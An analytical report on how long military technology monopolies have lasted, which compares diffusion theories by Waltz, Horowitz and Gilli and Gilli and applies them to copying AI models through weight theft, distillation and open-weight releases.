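| Dreadnought, Britain over Germany | 3 | 2.8 | 6 | 2 near enemy coasts, otherwise never ended |
| Jet engine, Britain over the Soviet Union | 5 | 3 | 5 | Not ended |
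| Atomic bomb, United States over the Soviet Union | 4.1 | At least 4 | More than 15 in numbers, less for deterrence | Not ended |
| Quiet submarines, United States over the Soviet Union | Unknown | 17 | At least 23 | Not ended by 1991 |
| Stealth aircraft, United States over China | 33 | 34 | About 20 for fighters, or not ended | Not ended |
| Regional reconnaissance-strike complex, United States over China | At most 38 | 12–25 | Unknown | Not ended |

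The parity lag for stealth is shorter than the fielding lag because it starts with the F-22 in 2005, not the F-117 in 1983.

The median fielding lag is about 11 years, using the midpoint of each range. That is halfway between the two middle cases, the Ming cannon at 5 years and the quiet submarine at 17, so removing any one case would move the median to 5 or 17. The mean is even less stable, at 33 years with Greek fire and 12 without it.

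| Cases included | Median fielding lag |
|---|---|
| All eight | 11 years |
| All except Greek fire | 5 years |
| Peer rivals only | 4.5 years |
| Peer rivals only, without Greek fire | 4 years |
| The shortest contest in each case | 5.5 years |
| The longest contest in each case | At least 28 years |

If only peer rivals count, stealth aircraft and the reconnaissance-strike complex are excluded, because China could not realistically have matched either when the United States first fielded it.

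The last two rows matter more because most of the cases contain several contests, and someone has to choose which one to count. In jet engines, for example, Germany led Britain by about three months with the first jet fighters, while the United States has led China by at least 21 years in supercruise engines. A writer could make monopolies look short or long by choosing different contests from these eight cases, even if every date were correct.

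The median demonstration lag is 5 years for the six cases that have one. The median parity lag is about 15 years or more if nuclear parity means matching American numbers. The neutralization lag has no useful median, because most of these lags have not ended.

### A survival estimate

The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical research, can include censored cases, meaning monopolies whose full length is unknown. Each time a monopoly ends, the method multiplies the estimated share of survivors by the fraction of the remaining monopolies that lasted beyond that point. It counts a censored monopoly as a survivor until observation ends, then excludes it from later calculations.

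Applying it here requires different rivals for two of the cases. Stealth aircraft are measured against the Soviet Union, the rival they were built for, and drop out in 1991, after 8 years. The worldwide reconnaissance-strike complex replaces the regional one and drops out after 23 years (2003 to 2026).

| Years after fielding | Monopolies remaining | What happens | Estimated share lasting longer |
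|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 8 | Dreadnought ends | 88% |
| 3 | 7 | Jet engine ends | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | Atomic bomb ends | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | Heavy cannon ends | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | Stealth aircraft drop out | 50% |
| 17 | 3 | Quiet submarines end | 33% |
| 23 | 2 | Worldwide complex drops out | 33% |
| 125–230 | 1 | Greek fire ends | 0% |

By this estimate, half of monopolies last more than 5 years and a third last more than 17. Leaving out the two censored cases would lower the share lasting more than 17 years to a sixth. Counting stealth as a 34-year monopoly over China would instead raise that share only slightly, to 38 percent.

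The method assumes that a censored monopoly would have been as likely to continue as the others that had lasted as long. This assumption is doubtful for stealth, because Soviet economic weakness would probably have slowed a stealth program too.

Eight cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of monopolies lasting more than five years could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent. They are not random, since several are famous because they lasted so long, and the Soviet Union is the rival in half of them. The cases are enough to refute the claims that monopolies always end quickly or that a determined rival always needs decades, but not to estimate the probability that the next monopoly will last more than five years.

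### Bostrom's six races

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technology races to judge how far a leading AI project might get ahead of its competitors. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes his finding as a gap of a few months to a few years.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
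| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The median gap is 20 months, much shorter than in the eight cases. Bostrom calls the gaps very approximate, and they depend on definitions. His 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb ends with the two-stage Soviet test of 1955, although his table gives 1953. His one-month gap for human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and a 15-minute American flight that did not reach orbit. An American first orbited ten months after Gagarin. He dates missiles by deployment, which puts the United States first, although the Soviet Union had test-flown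 one in 1957.

Three of the six races also depended on the same large rockets, so they are not really separate observations. In most of the races, both superpowers already had serious programs when the first one succeeded. The gaps therefore show how far apart two committed rivals finish, not how long a monopoly lasts when the rival starts late. By Bostrom's dates, China did not have MIRVs until 2007, 37 years after the United States.

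Even equally capable projects are likely to finish at different times. Bostrom suggests treating each project's finishing time as a draw from a normal distribution. If two projects have the same average finishing time and a standard deviation of σ, the expected gap between them is about 1.13σ, or about 20 months when σ is 18 months. A lead of a year or two can therefore be luck, and is weak evidence of which side is better. Bostrom also doubts that globalization and surveillance could eliminate such gaps, since a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch even if it can watch the leader closely.

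### Brow's three cases and the radar lead

Brow compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth on four variables: political context, scientific and industrial capacity, security (how well the innovator kept its secrets) and systemic integration (how well it built the technology into its forces and strategy).

Radar was the shortest monopoly Brow studied. In the mid-1930s, British researchers were trying to show that a radio "death ray" would not work when they found that aircraft disturbed radio waves. Britain began building Chain Home, a line of coastal stations that used a wavelength of 12 meters. Germany's Freya radar of 1938 used much shorter waves and was more accurate, with a range of 40 to 75 kilometers. Germany was also pulling ahead of Britain on the index of national power Brow uses. The two were about equal in 1930, but by 1940 Germany had 17 percent of the world total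 and Britain 9 percent.

Britain, however, had one clear purpose, to prevent a repeat of the German air raids of the First World War. Its commanders used radar to keep fighters on the ground until bombers were coming, instead of wearing out pilots on constant patrols. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about £10 million, the price of one battleship. German leaders were planning quick offensives and saw less need for a defensive network. Their fighter units relied on their own local radars.

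Both sides also misread good intelligence. In the summer of 1939 Germany sent a Zeppelin to listen for British radar, but its receivers were tuned to short wavelengths like those of German sets. The Germans detected Britain's 12-meter signals at some point, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use such long waves for radar. The same year, a German scientist sent the British a letter describing German radar, but the British armed services dismissed it as disinformation.

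Brow estimates that the British advantage lasted about nine months in 1940, the period of the Battle of Britain. That estimate is generous, since historians usually date the battle from July to October. Germany built an effective warning system of its own once Allied bombers began attacking in large numbers.

Brow's other two durations are less than five years for the atomic bomb and nearly twenty for stealth, from the mid-1980s to 2002. But he marks the end of each of the three differently, using a rival's test for the atomic bomb and better defenses for stealth. He chose 2002 partly because a Washington think tank published its first papers on those defenses that year, which is weak evidence that the defenses worked. By the measures used in this report, no countermeasure has yet removed most of stealth's advantage.

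Brow concludes that "it depends," which he admits is unsatisfying. He ranks integration and an unstable political context above industry and secrecy. He also expects advantages to be short in a world with two great powers. In a world with one, he expects them to last until somebody can match or counter them. He has only one case of each, so he cannot separate the effect of the political system from that of the technology. The monopoly on quiet submarines counts against his rule, because it lasted 17 years in the middle of the Cold War. But he is right that context matters, as the long American lead in stealth shows.

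### Whether diffusion has sped up

In 1994 Krepinevich argued that the advantages from military revolutions were increasingly short-lived. France took more than a century to respond fully to English archers and infantry. Other European armies needed at least a decade to compete with Napoleon's, and Germany had partly offset Britain's dreadnought advantage by 1910. He saw no prolonged monopolies in the previous two centuries, at least among major powers that could afford a technology and understood how to use it.

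The eight cases do not support him for the period since 1945. The three newest of the seven gunpowder-age monopolies were also the three longest, which would happen only once in 35 times if a monopoly's date made no difference to its length. Those odds overstate the evidence, because stealth is a famous case and the Soviet collapse prolonged two of the three. But even before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, stealth had outlasted the monopolies on heavy cannon, dreadnoughts, early jets and the atomic bomb.

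The evidence for a speedup over the very long run looks better, though the long-lasting early examples are among the best-kept secrets in history. The Greek fire monopoly lasted at least 125 years, and Bostrom adds that China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years and porcelain for about a thousand. In the 1520s, however, the Ming needed only about three years to copy Portuguese breech-loading guns. How long a monopoly lasted may have depended more on close contact with an enemy than on the century.

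Economists have much larger samples for civilian technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How do new technologies diffuse* (World Intellectual Property Organization) found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies.

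Comin and his coauthors inferred most of these arrival dates rather than observing them directly. They plot how much a country uses a technology, such as telephone lines relative to the size of its economy, against time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but a curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later and lower if the country uses it less. A model estimates the adoption lag from the horizontal shift and the intensity of use from the vertical shift.

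First adoption has become faster. According to the Foresight Institute's *More on the "is technological change accelerating" front*, an early version of this research found that the lag between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it shrank by 4.3 years for every ten years later the technology was invented. That trend cannot continue, since it would cut the average lag of 47 years to zero in about 110 years. Part of it may also be due to censoring, because the slowest adopters are missing from the data on recent inventions. A technology invented in 1990, for example, cannot yet have a lag of more than 36 years.

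Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first get a technology but falling further behind in how much they use it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites their work as evidence that the time from invention to wide use within a country may even have increased.

These lags cannot be compared directly with the military ones, because most of the countries are not rivals of the inventor and companies usually want to sell them the technology. But the distinction between first adoption and wide use also applies to military technology, even in the innovating country. Krepinevich points out that the United States dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs in its 1972 campaign over Southeast Asia, and roughly the same number in the Gulf War 19 years later.

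### Simple and complex weapons

The most advanced weapons have become far more complex, which may lengthen leads even as simpler technology spreads more easily. One way to test this is to compare leads over a single rival. The Soviet Union tried to match all of the following.

| Technology | First fielded by the West | Soviet fielding lag |
|---|---|---|
| Jet fighter | 1944 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | At least 4 years |
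| Deliverable two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1954 | About 1.7 years |
| Sidewinder missile | 1956 | 4–6 years |
| Quiet nuclear submarine | 1961 | 17 years |
| Laser-guided weapons | 1968 | About 8 years |
| MIRV | 1970 | 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft | 1983 | More than 8 years |

The lags are about 2 to 6 years for technologies from before 1960, and 5 to 17 or more years for later ones. This fits the idea that complexity lengthens leads, but the Soviet economy was weakening over the same decades, which may also have lengthened the lags. The difference in lag between MIRVs and quiet submarines, which the United States fielded only nine years apart, is larger than any trend over time.

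Catching up also took longer with the newer aircraft. The Soviets copied the B-29 in about two years, while China took about twenty to develop the J-20. Some of the difference is because the Soviets had an actual B-29 to copy, while China was designing a new aircraft.

The evidence that simple weapons now spread faster between rivals is weaker than it seems. The Soviet Union took four to six years to field its copy of the Sidewinder missile, longer than the Ming took to field copies of Portuguese guns. It is clearer that more kinds of groups can now get accurate weapons, since even criminal gangs can buy drones.

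Both trends can appear within one technology, depending on what is measured. *Engines of Power* (2021) argues that general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, take especially long to spread because they require other inventions, new skills and reorganization. Computers and hearing aids contained transistors within a decade of the transistor's introduction, but telephone networks took much longer to adopt them. Similarly, the Soviet Union fielded laser-guided missiles but never built the network to find targets for them.

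## Why some innovations spread faster than others

The Soviet Union fielded MIRVs five years after the United States but took seventeen years to field a quiet submarine. Political scientists have three main explanations for differences like this. Kenneth Waltz expected competition to force rivals to copy one another. Michael Horowitz thinks the speed depends on how much money and reorganization an innovation requires, and Gilli and Gilli think it depends on how complex the weapon is.

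### Money and reorganization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which sets out adoption-capacity theory, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt an innovation, a state must be able to pay for it and its armed forces must be able to change how they recruit, train and operate. The money an innovation requires is its financial intensity, and a military's ability to reorganize is its organizational capital.

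Financial intensity depends mainly on the cost of each unit and is lower if civilians also use the technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives railroads as an example. Companies built dense networks to carry goods, so no army could keep an advantage in rail transport for long. But armies needed more than money and access to use new technology well. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph, and the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them.

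Organizational capital is harder to measure. YRIS's *Book Review*, a student essay on Horowitz's book, describes his three indicators. He reads internal documents to see how broadly a military defines its task, because a force that identifies itself with one way of fighting will resist others. He checks how much of its budget goes to experiments, and he counts the years since the country last changed its regime or lost a major war, assuming that older organizations are more rigid.

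Horowitz rates how much reorganization an innovation demands by looking at the organizational capital of its first user. This keeps the rating separate from the later adoptions he wants to explain, but an unusual first user can distort it.

| Money needed | Reorganization needed | Expected spread | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few adopters, slowly | The first to master it, for a long time |
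| High | Low | Rich states, then others as costs fall | Existing great powers |
| Low | High | Flexible newcomers, while established forces hold back | Small or new actors |
| Low | Low | Almost everyone, quickly | Nobody for long |

Horowitz studied four innovations. He puts aircraft carriers in the top row, nuclear weapons in the second and suicide bombing in the third, and has no case for the bottom row. He rates the fourth innovation, battleship fleets, medium on both counts.

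### Why so few navies mastered the aircraft carrier

The British navy finished the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. The British were the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and at first they valued carriers mainly for launching aircraft to spot where a battleship's shells fell. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own.

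Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* points out that the British, American and Japanese navies had similar carrier technology between the wars but built different institutions around it. Horowitz blames Britain's attachment to the battleship for its failure to make better use of the carrier, which it had invented. But Britain also had air bases near many of the places where it expected to fight, and its ships would face land-based bombers in the North Sea and the Mediterranean. British carriers may have suited those conditions, so they are weaker evidence that the navy misunderstood its own invention.

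As late as 1939, few observers foresaw how quickly aircraft carriers would change naval warfare, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton*. The war made their value obvious. In November 1940, British carrier aircraft disabled three Italian battleships in harbor at Taranto. A year later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with aircraft from six carriers, and in June 1942 the Americans sank four of those carriers at Midway. By the summer of 1945, the US carrier fleet was larger than all others combined.

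After that every navy knew what carriers could do, and some could buy one. Britain sold several of its surplus carriers abroad. Brazil, which had bought a dreadnought from a British yard half a century earlier, bought one and named it *Minas Gerais*. The Brazilian navy and air force then argued for years over which of them would fly the planes.

An aircraft carrier is easier to buy than to operate. Crews have to launch and land aircraft on a moving deck while commanders coordinate those aircraft with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it. China has made progress since then, and in November 2025 it commissioned its third carrier, which has electromagnetic catapults.

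Most countries chose to counter aircraft carriers instead of building them. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes Horowitz's finding that they vastly preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles. Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* lists only seven countries that fly fixed-wing aircraft from ships. The list omits India and predates Britain's return to carriers, but the group is still small.

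The number of countries that have adopted carriers depends on the definition of adoption. YRIS objects that Horowitz sets the standard so high that a French carrier with catapults does not meet it. Many countries also never needed a carrier, so their lack of one is weak evidence that they couldn't run one. The Soviet failure is better evidence for Horowitz, because the Soviet navy wanted carriers and already had a large fleet.

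### Nuclear weapons and battleships

Horowitz thinks nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but little reorganization, since even a few crude bombs make a state much more powerful. He expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain experience. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose American protection instead.

YRIS objects that North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, has nuclear weapons. Horowitz could answer that a state can spread the cost over many years, and North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006. But a government that will impoverish its people to get a weapon can afford much more than its income suggests, as Stalin showed. Financial intensity is a poor guide to how fast a weapon will spread unless we also know how badly states want it.

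The dreadnought spread to the other industrial naval powers within a few years, as Horowitz would expect of an innovation that makes moderate demands. He adds that newer naval powers such as Germany gained because they had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

According to Horowitz, whose account Larsen (2018) retells in *Power and Arms*, the French navy was the first to deploy an ironclad warship, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship, all between 1850 and 1880. It gained no lasting advantage over Britain. Horowitz attributes this to disagreements that kept the navy from building a strategy around its inventions, but Britain's larger shipbuilding industry is at least as good an explanation.

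### A test on 233 terrorist groups

Few states have adopted any one of these innovations, so Horowitz ran his largest statistical test on terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing. The tactic is cheap, at a commonly estimated $150 per bomb, but a group that adopts it has to change whom it recruits and how it trains them, and it loses a member in every attack.

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz started with a database of 823 groups from 1968 to 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He then used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a group changed the odds that it ever used suicide bombing.

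Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adopting suicide attacks was 50 to 60 percent in a group's first five years. It fell to 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. The coefficients imply that each extra year cut the odds of adoption by about 10 percent. For other groups, the probability never exceeded 7.5 percent, and age had no significant effect. Nationalist groups were no more likely than others to adopt the tactic, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's theory that groups use it to resist foreign occupation.

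Contact with experienced groups also helped suicide bombing spread. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, it sent operatives to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah, despite their religious differences. Groups with strong links to al-Qaeda were in turn more likely to adopt the tactic. Older organizations with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it.

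### Whether age measures flexibility

In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reanalyzed the data and concluded that the case does not support adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz defended his work, and Gilli and Gilli (2015) answered him point by point in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

They object most strongly to how he calculated age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had already disappeared. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore has an age of 23, and one that existed only in 2005 has an age of 1. The variable actually measures when a group began. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and their founders may have intended to use the tactic from the start.

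Horowitz replied that the relevant date is when a group started, because his theory predicts that groups founded before the tactic appeared in the early 1980s should be less likely to adopt it. He also ran new tests that accounted for when each group was last active and excluded groups that ended before 1987. These changes deal with groups that disappeared before they had much to copy, but they cannot show whether newer groups were more flexible or just more interested. Gilli and Gilli therefore have the stronger argument.

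Gilli and Gilli also proposed measuring a group's flexibility by its size, since the business research Horowitz drew on found that large firms struggle with disruptive change. Horowitz called size theoretically irrelevant, although he had suggested in a footnote to his article that larger groups might be less likely to adopt. In Gilli and Gilli's tests, size either made no difference or made adoption more likely.

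Their last objection is that Horowitz assumed every group had a motive for suicide bombing, so he treated any group that did not use it as unable to. To measure motive, they added to the models the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks cannot reach their targets. Horowitz's age variable then lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. He answered that armored vehicles have little to do with attacks on police stations or Israeli buses. They replied that about 77 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well protected.

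Armored vehicles are a crude measure of motive, and a loss of statistical significance does not prove that age has no effect. But Horowitz's largest test cannot distinguish groups that were unable to adopt the tactic from groups that did not want to. Gilli and Gilli still accept that organization matters elsewhere, and say they found in their own research that it slows the spread of military drones.

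### Waltz and the pressure to copy

Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped much of the later debate, saw states as competitors that must keep up or suffer. Gilli and Gilli quote him as saying that rival powers end up with weapons that look "much the same all over the world." He was writing about great powers, so the many countries without aircraft carriers don't contradict him.

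His claim sets no time limit, so it is hard to refute. Even if a rival takes thirty years to copy a weapon, someone defending the claim can say that the pressure eventually worked. The claim is useful for estimating how long monopolies last only if it means that serious rivals copy each other quickly.

Gilli and Gilli ask why states would pay to innovate if copying were easy. One answer is that even a short lead can be worth the cost if the innovator uses it to build the new weapon in large numbers, as Britain did with the dreadnought.

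### Complexity and know-how

In *International Security*, Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation saves time and money only if the imitator can acquire the necessary skills and facilities fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads before the weapon is out of date. They think both conditions held around 1900 but neither does now.

To use foreign know-how, a country needs laboratories, industry, skills and experience, which together are called absorptive capacity. Capacity built up in civilian work used to carry over to weapons. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce started making aircraft engines and was delivering a reliable one within a year. In the 1930s, Germany took about three years to go from almost no aircraft industry to one of the best. Modern weapons require far more specialized skills. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has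 5.6 million. Japan led the world in much of high technology in the 1980s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

Know-how has also become tacit and organizational, so people learn it by working together and no single engineer has all of it. One of the article's examples is Fogbank, the code name of a material in American nuclear warheads. The United States produced Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. By the time it needed more to refurbish old warheads, almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The country failed repeatedly and spent ten years and more than $90 million before it succeeded.

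If the original maker had this much trouble, a rival working from stolen documents should expect more. But the rival only needs a material that does the same job, not Fogbank itself. $90 million is a small sum for a nuclear weapons program, so the example is better evidence that losing know-how causes delays than that it is expensive.

### Scoring the theories

Horowitz tested his theory on two of the eight cases, dreadnoughts and nuclear weapons. Gilli and Gilli tested theirs on dreadnoughts and stealth fighters. Applying either theory to the other cases takes some judgment. In the table, "fitted afterward" means the theory can account for the case only with an explanation added once the outcome was known.

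| Monopoly | Fielding lag in years | Waltz: competition | Horowitz: money and reorganization | Gilli and Gilli: complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | 125–230 | Fails | Fails | Outside its period |
| Heavy cannon | 5 | Predicts | Predicts | Outside its period |
| Dreadnought | 2.8 | Predicts | Predicts (own case) | Predicts (own case) |
| Jet engine | 3 | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
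| Atomic bomb | At least 4 | Predicts | Predicts (own case) | Fails |
| Quiet submarines | 17 | Fails | Fitted afterward | Predicts |
| Stealth aircraft | 34 | Fitted afterward | Fitted afterward | Predicts (own case) |
| Regional reconnaissance-strike complex | 12–25 | Fitted afterward | Predicts | Predicts |

The Arabs had the money, the ships and strong reasons to copy Greek fire, so both Waltz and Horowitz would have expected them to copy it sooner. Secrecy has little place in either theory. Gilli and Gilli write about the period since the late nineteenth century, but their point about know-how divided among many people fits Roland's account of how the Byzantines kept the secret.

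Waltz's theory works best where the rivals were at war or preparing for it. It is the only one of the three theories published before the outcomes of the last three cases were clear, and those are the modern cases it fits worst. His defenders can explain the long lead in stealth by the lack of a serious challenger in the 1990s. Submarines are harder to explain, because the Soviet Union was under intense pressure for the whole 17 years.

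Horowitz's theory works best for the reconnaissance-strike complex, which needs expensive satellites and forces that can share targets within minutes. Even the US Air Force took nearly two decades to reorganize around guided bombs. The theory fits submarines less well, because the Soviet navy already had nuclear submarines and crews, and quieter ones did not require a new way of fighting. A defender could cite the shipyards' reluctance to accept the cost, but nothing in the theory would have led anyone to expect a 17-year delay. In 2018, Horowitz attributed the slow spread of stealth to its high cost, complexity and lack of civilian uses, but by then the American lead was already long, and Gilli and Gilli were about to publish their own argument about complexity.

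Complexity is the explanation with the best record, predicting correctly in five of six cases, although Gilli and Gilli chose two of those five. The atomic bomb was among the most complex projects of its time, yet the Soviets matched it about as fast as they matched the jet fighter, and they matched the hydrogen bomb even faster.

A larger problem with the complexity theory's score is that weapons have become more complex over time, so complexity is hard to separate from date in this sample. A rule with no theory behind it, that monopolies lasted longer if they began after 1960, correctly sorts all seven cases since Greek fire. The exceptions to the complexity theory, MIRVs and hydrogen bombs, are more informative. Both were complex, but the Soviet Union matched them within five years because it already had large missile and nuclear programs. That suggests a rival's experience matters more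 than complexity alone, which is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's account of absorptive capacity.

Two examples from outside the table distinguish Horowitz's theory from Gilli and Gilli's. China has trailed the United States in supercruise engines for at least 21 years, even though it had plenty of money and an air force does not have to reorganize to use a better engine, which supports Gilli and Gilli. The English longbow was cheap, simple and no secret, yet France took more than a century to respond fully to the way the English used it, which supports Horowitz. Aircraft carriers require both difficult engineering and a reorganized navy, which is probably why the Soviet Union never mastered them and China has needed decades.

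## What the record implies for AI software that can be copied

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without learning how to build it. None of the weapons in the eight cases worked this way. A spy who photographed every drawing of a jet engine, for example, still had to learn to build one.

A country with the weights still needs chips and data centers to run the model, people who can train a better one, and armed forces that can use it. In December 2026 China was a few months behind the United States in publicly available models but probably years behind in chips.

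### What copies easily and what does not

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can still read the methods that researchers publish. It can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Distillation copies only the abilities that the questions bring out, but a company that sells access to its model cannot easily prevent it, because ordinary customers also send questions and keep the answers.

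Chips and data centers take much longer to copy than software. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center. Experienced research teams also take a long time to build, because much of what they know is hard to write down. Armed forces may be the slowest of all to change. The US Air Force, for example, was slow to adopt guided bombs.

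Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory implies that some AI capabilities will spread more widely than others. Running a small copied model takes little money or reorganization, so that ability should spread to almost everyone. Training the best models takes enormous sums but little military reorganization, which should favor rich states. Rebuilding an army around AI takes a great deal of reorganization, which should favor flexible forces, even in countries without the best models.

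Gilli and Gilli's complexity theory applies well to chips but poorly to model weights. Even with stolen data on American stealth fighters, China took about twenty years to field its own, partly because the data left out much of what the builders knew. Stolen weights would include all the information a user needs to run the model, but not how to train the next one. A thief without a good research team would therefore have a model that soon went out of date, as the Soviet copy of the B-29 did.

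The two theories differ most on what happens once several countries have similar models and enough chips. If Horowitz is right, the armed forces that reorganize first would gain an advantage. If Gilli and Gilli are right, the advantage would go to the countries with the most experience building software into complicated weapons, which in 2026 means mainly the United States.

### Theft and distillation so far

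The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after the company began giving researchers access to it. The best-known criminal case concerns hardware instead of weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers. Those secrets may have been worth stealing because they belong to the part of AI that is hard to copy.

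Spies may have taken much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs think Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated the labs. This claim is secondhand, and an agent inside a company may not have obtained its model weights. But historians learned about Klaus Fuchs's spying years after it happened, so the lack of a public case in 2026 is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model.

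Distillation is better documented, though mostly by the companies that complain about it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and favors tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to emphasize copying, but it also has the account records. Outsiders cannot tell how much worse the Chinese models would have been without those exchanges.

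In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against several of these channels at once. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. Parekh depicts the American lead growing as a result, from between three and six months to nine months. A few weeks is too short to test that, because models released in early December had probably finished most of their training before the new restrictions.

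### How far behind the followers are

The best public measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies run on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

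The 93 days include 29 after Kimi's developer released its weights. The lag on the day of release was 64 days, which is more comparable to a demonstration lag. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record for closed models to 368. No open-weight model had matched that, so the lag at that level was still growing. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

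Other estimates measure the gap differently. The research group Epoch AI combines many results into an index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses only cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with secret questions. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives an overall judgment of how large the gap has always been.

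| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
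| Interconnects | Overall judgment | 6–18 months |

Public and private tests give different results, which is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lag. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, and followers have the most to gain from appearing to have caught up. If the private tests are fairer, the true lag is about twice what the public tests indicate.

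It is also unclear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is growing. An apparently earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the lag at three months, compared with an average of four for 2026. But in Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, which suggests the lag is shrinking. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is a long way to extend a trend that depends on a few models.

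All these estimates leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and a Chinese company publishes its own as soon as it is ready, a measured lag of three months is really seven. Unreleased Chinese models would shorten the true lag, but companies that give their weights away seem less likely to be holding back something much better.

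One recent case shows both a hidden lead and its end. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company gave it only to selected defenders of important software, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that about five months later the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with similar abilities. They work for Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting its restricted release as useful, but their five-month figure is close to Barry's. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

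### Chips as the bottleneck

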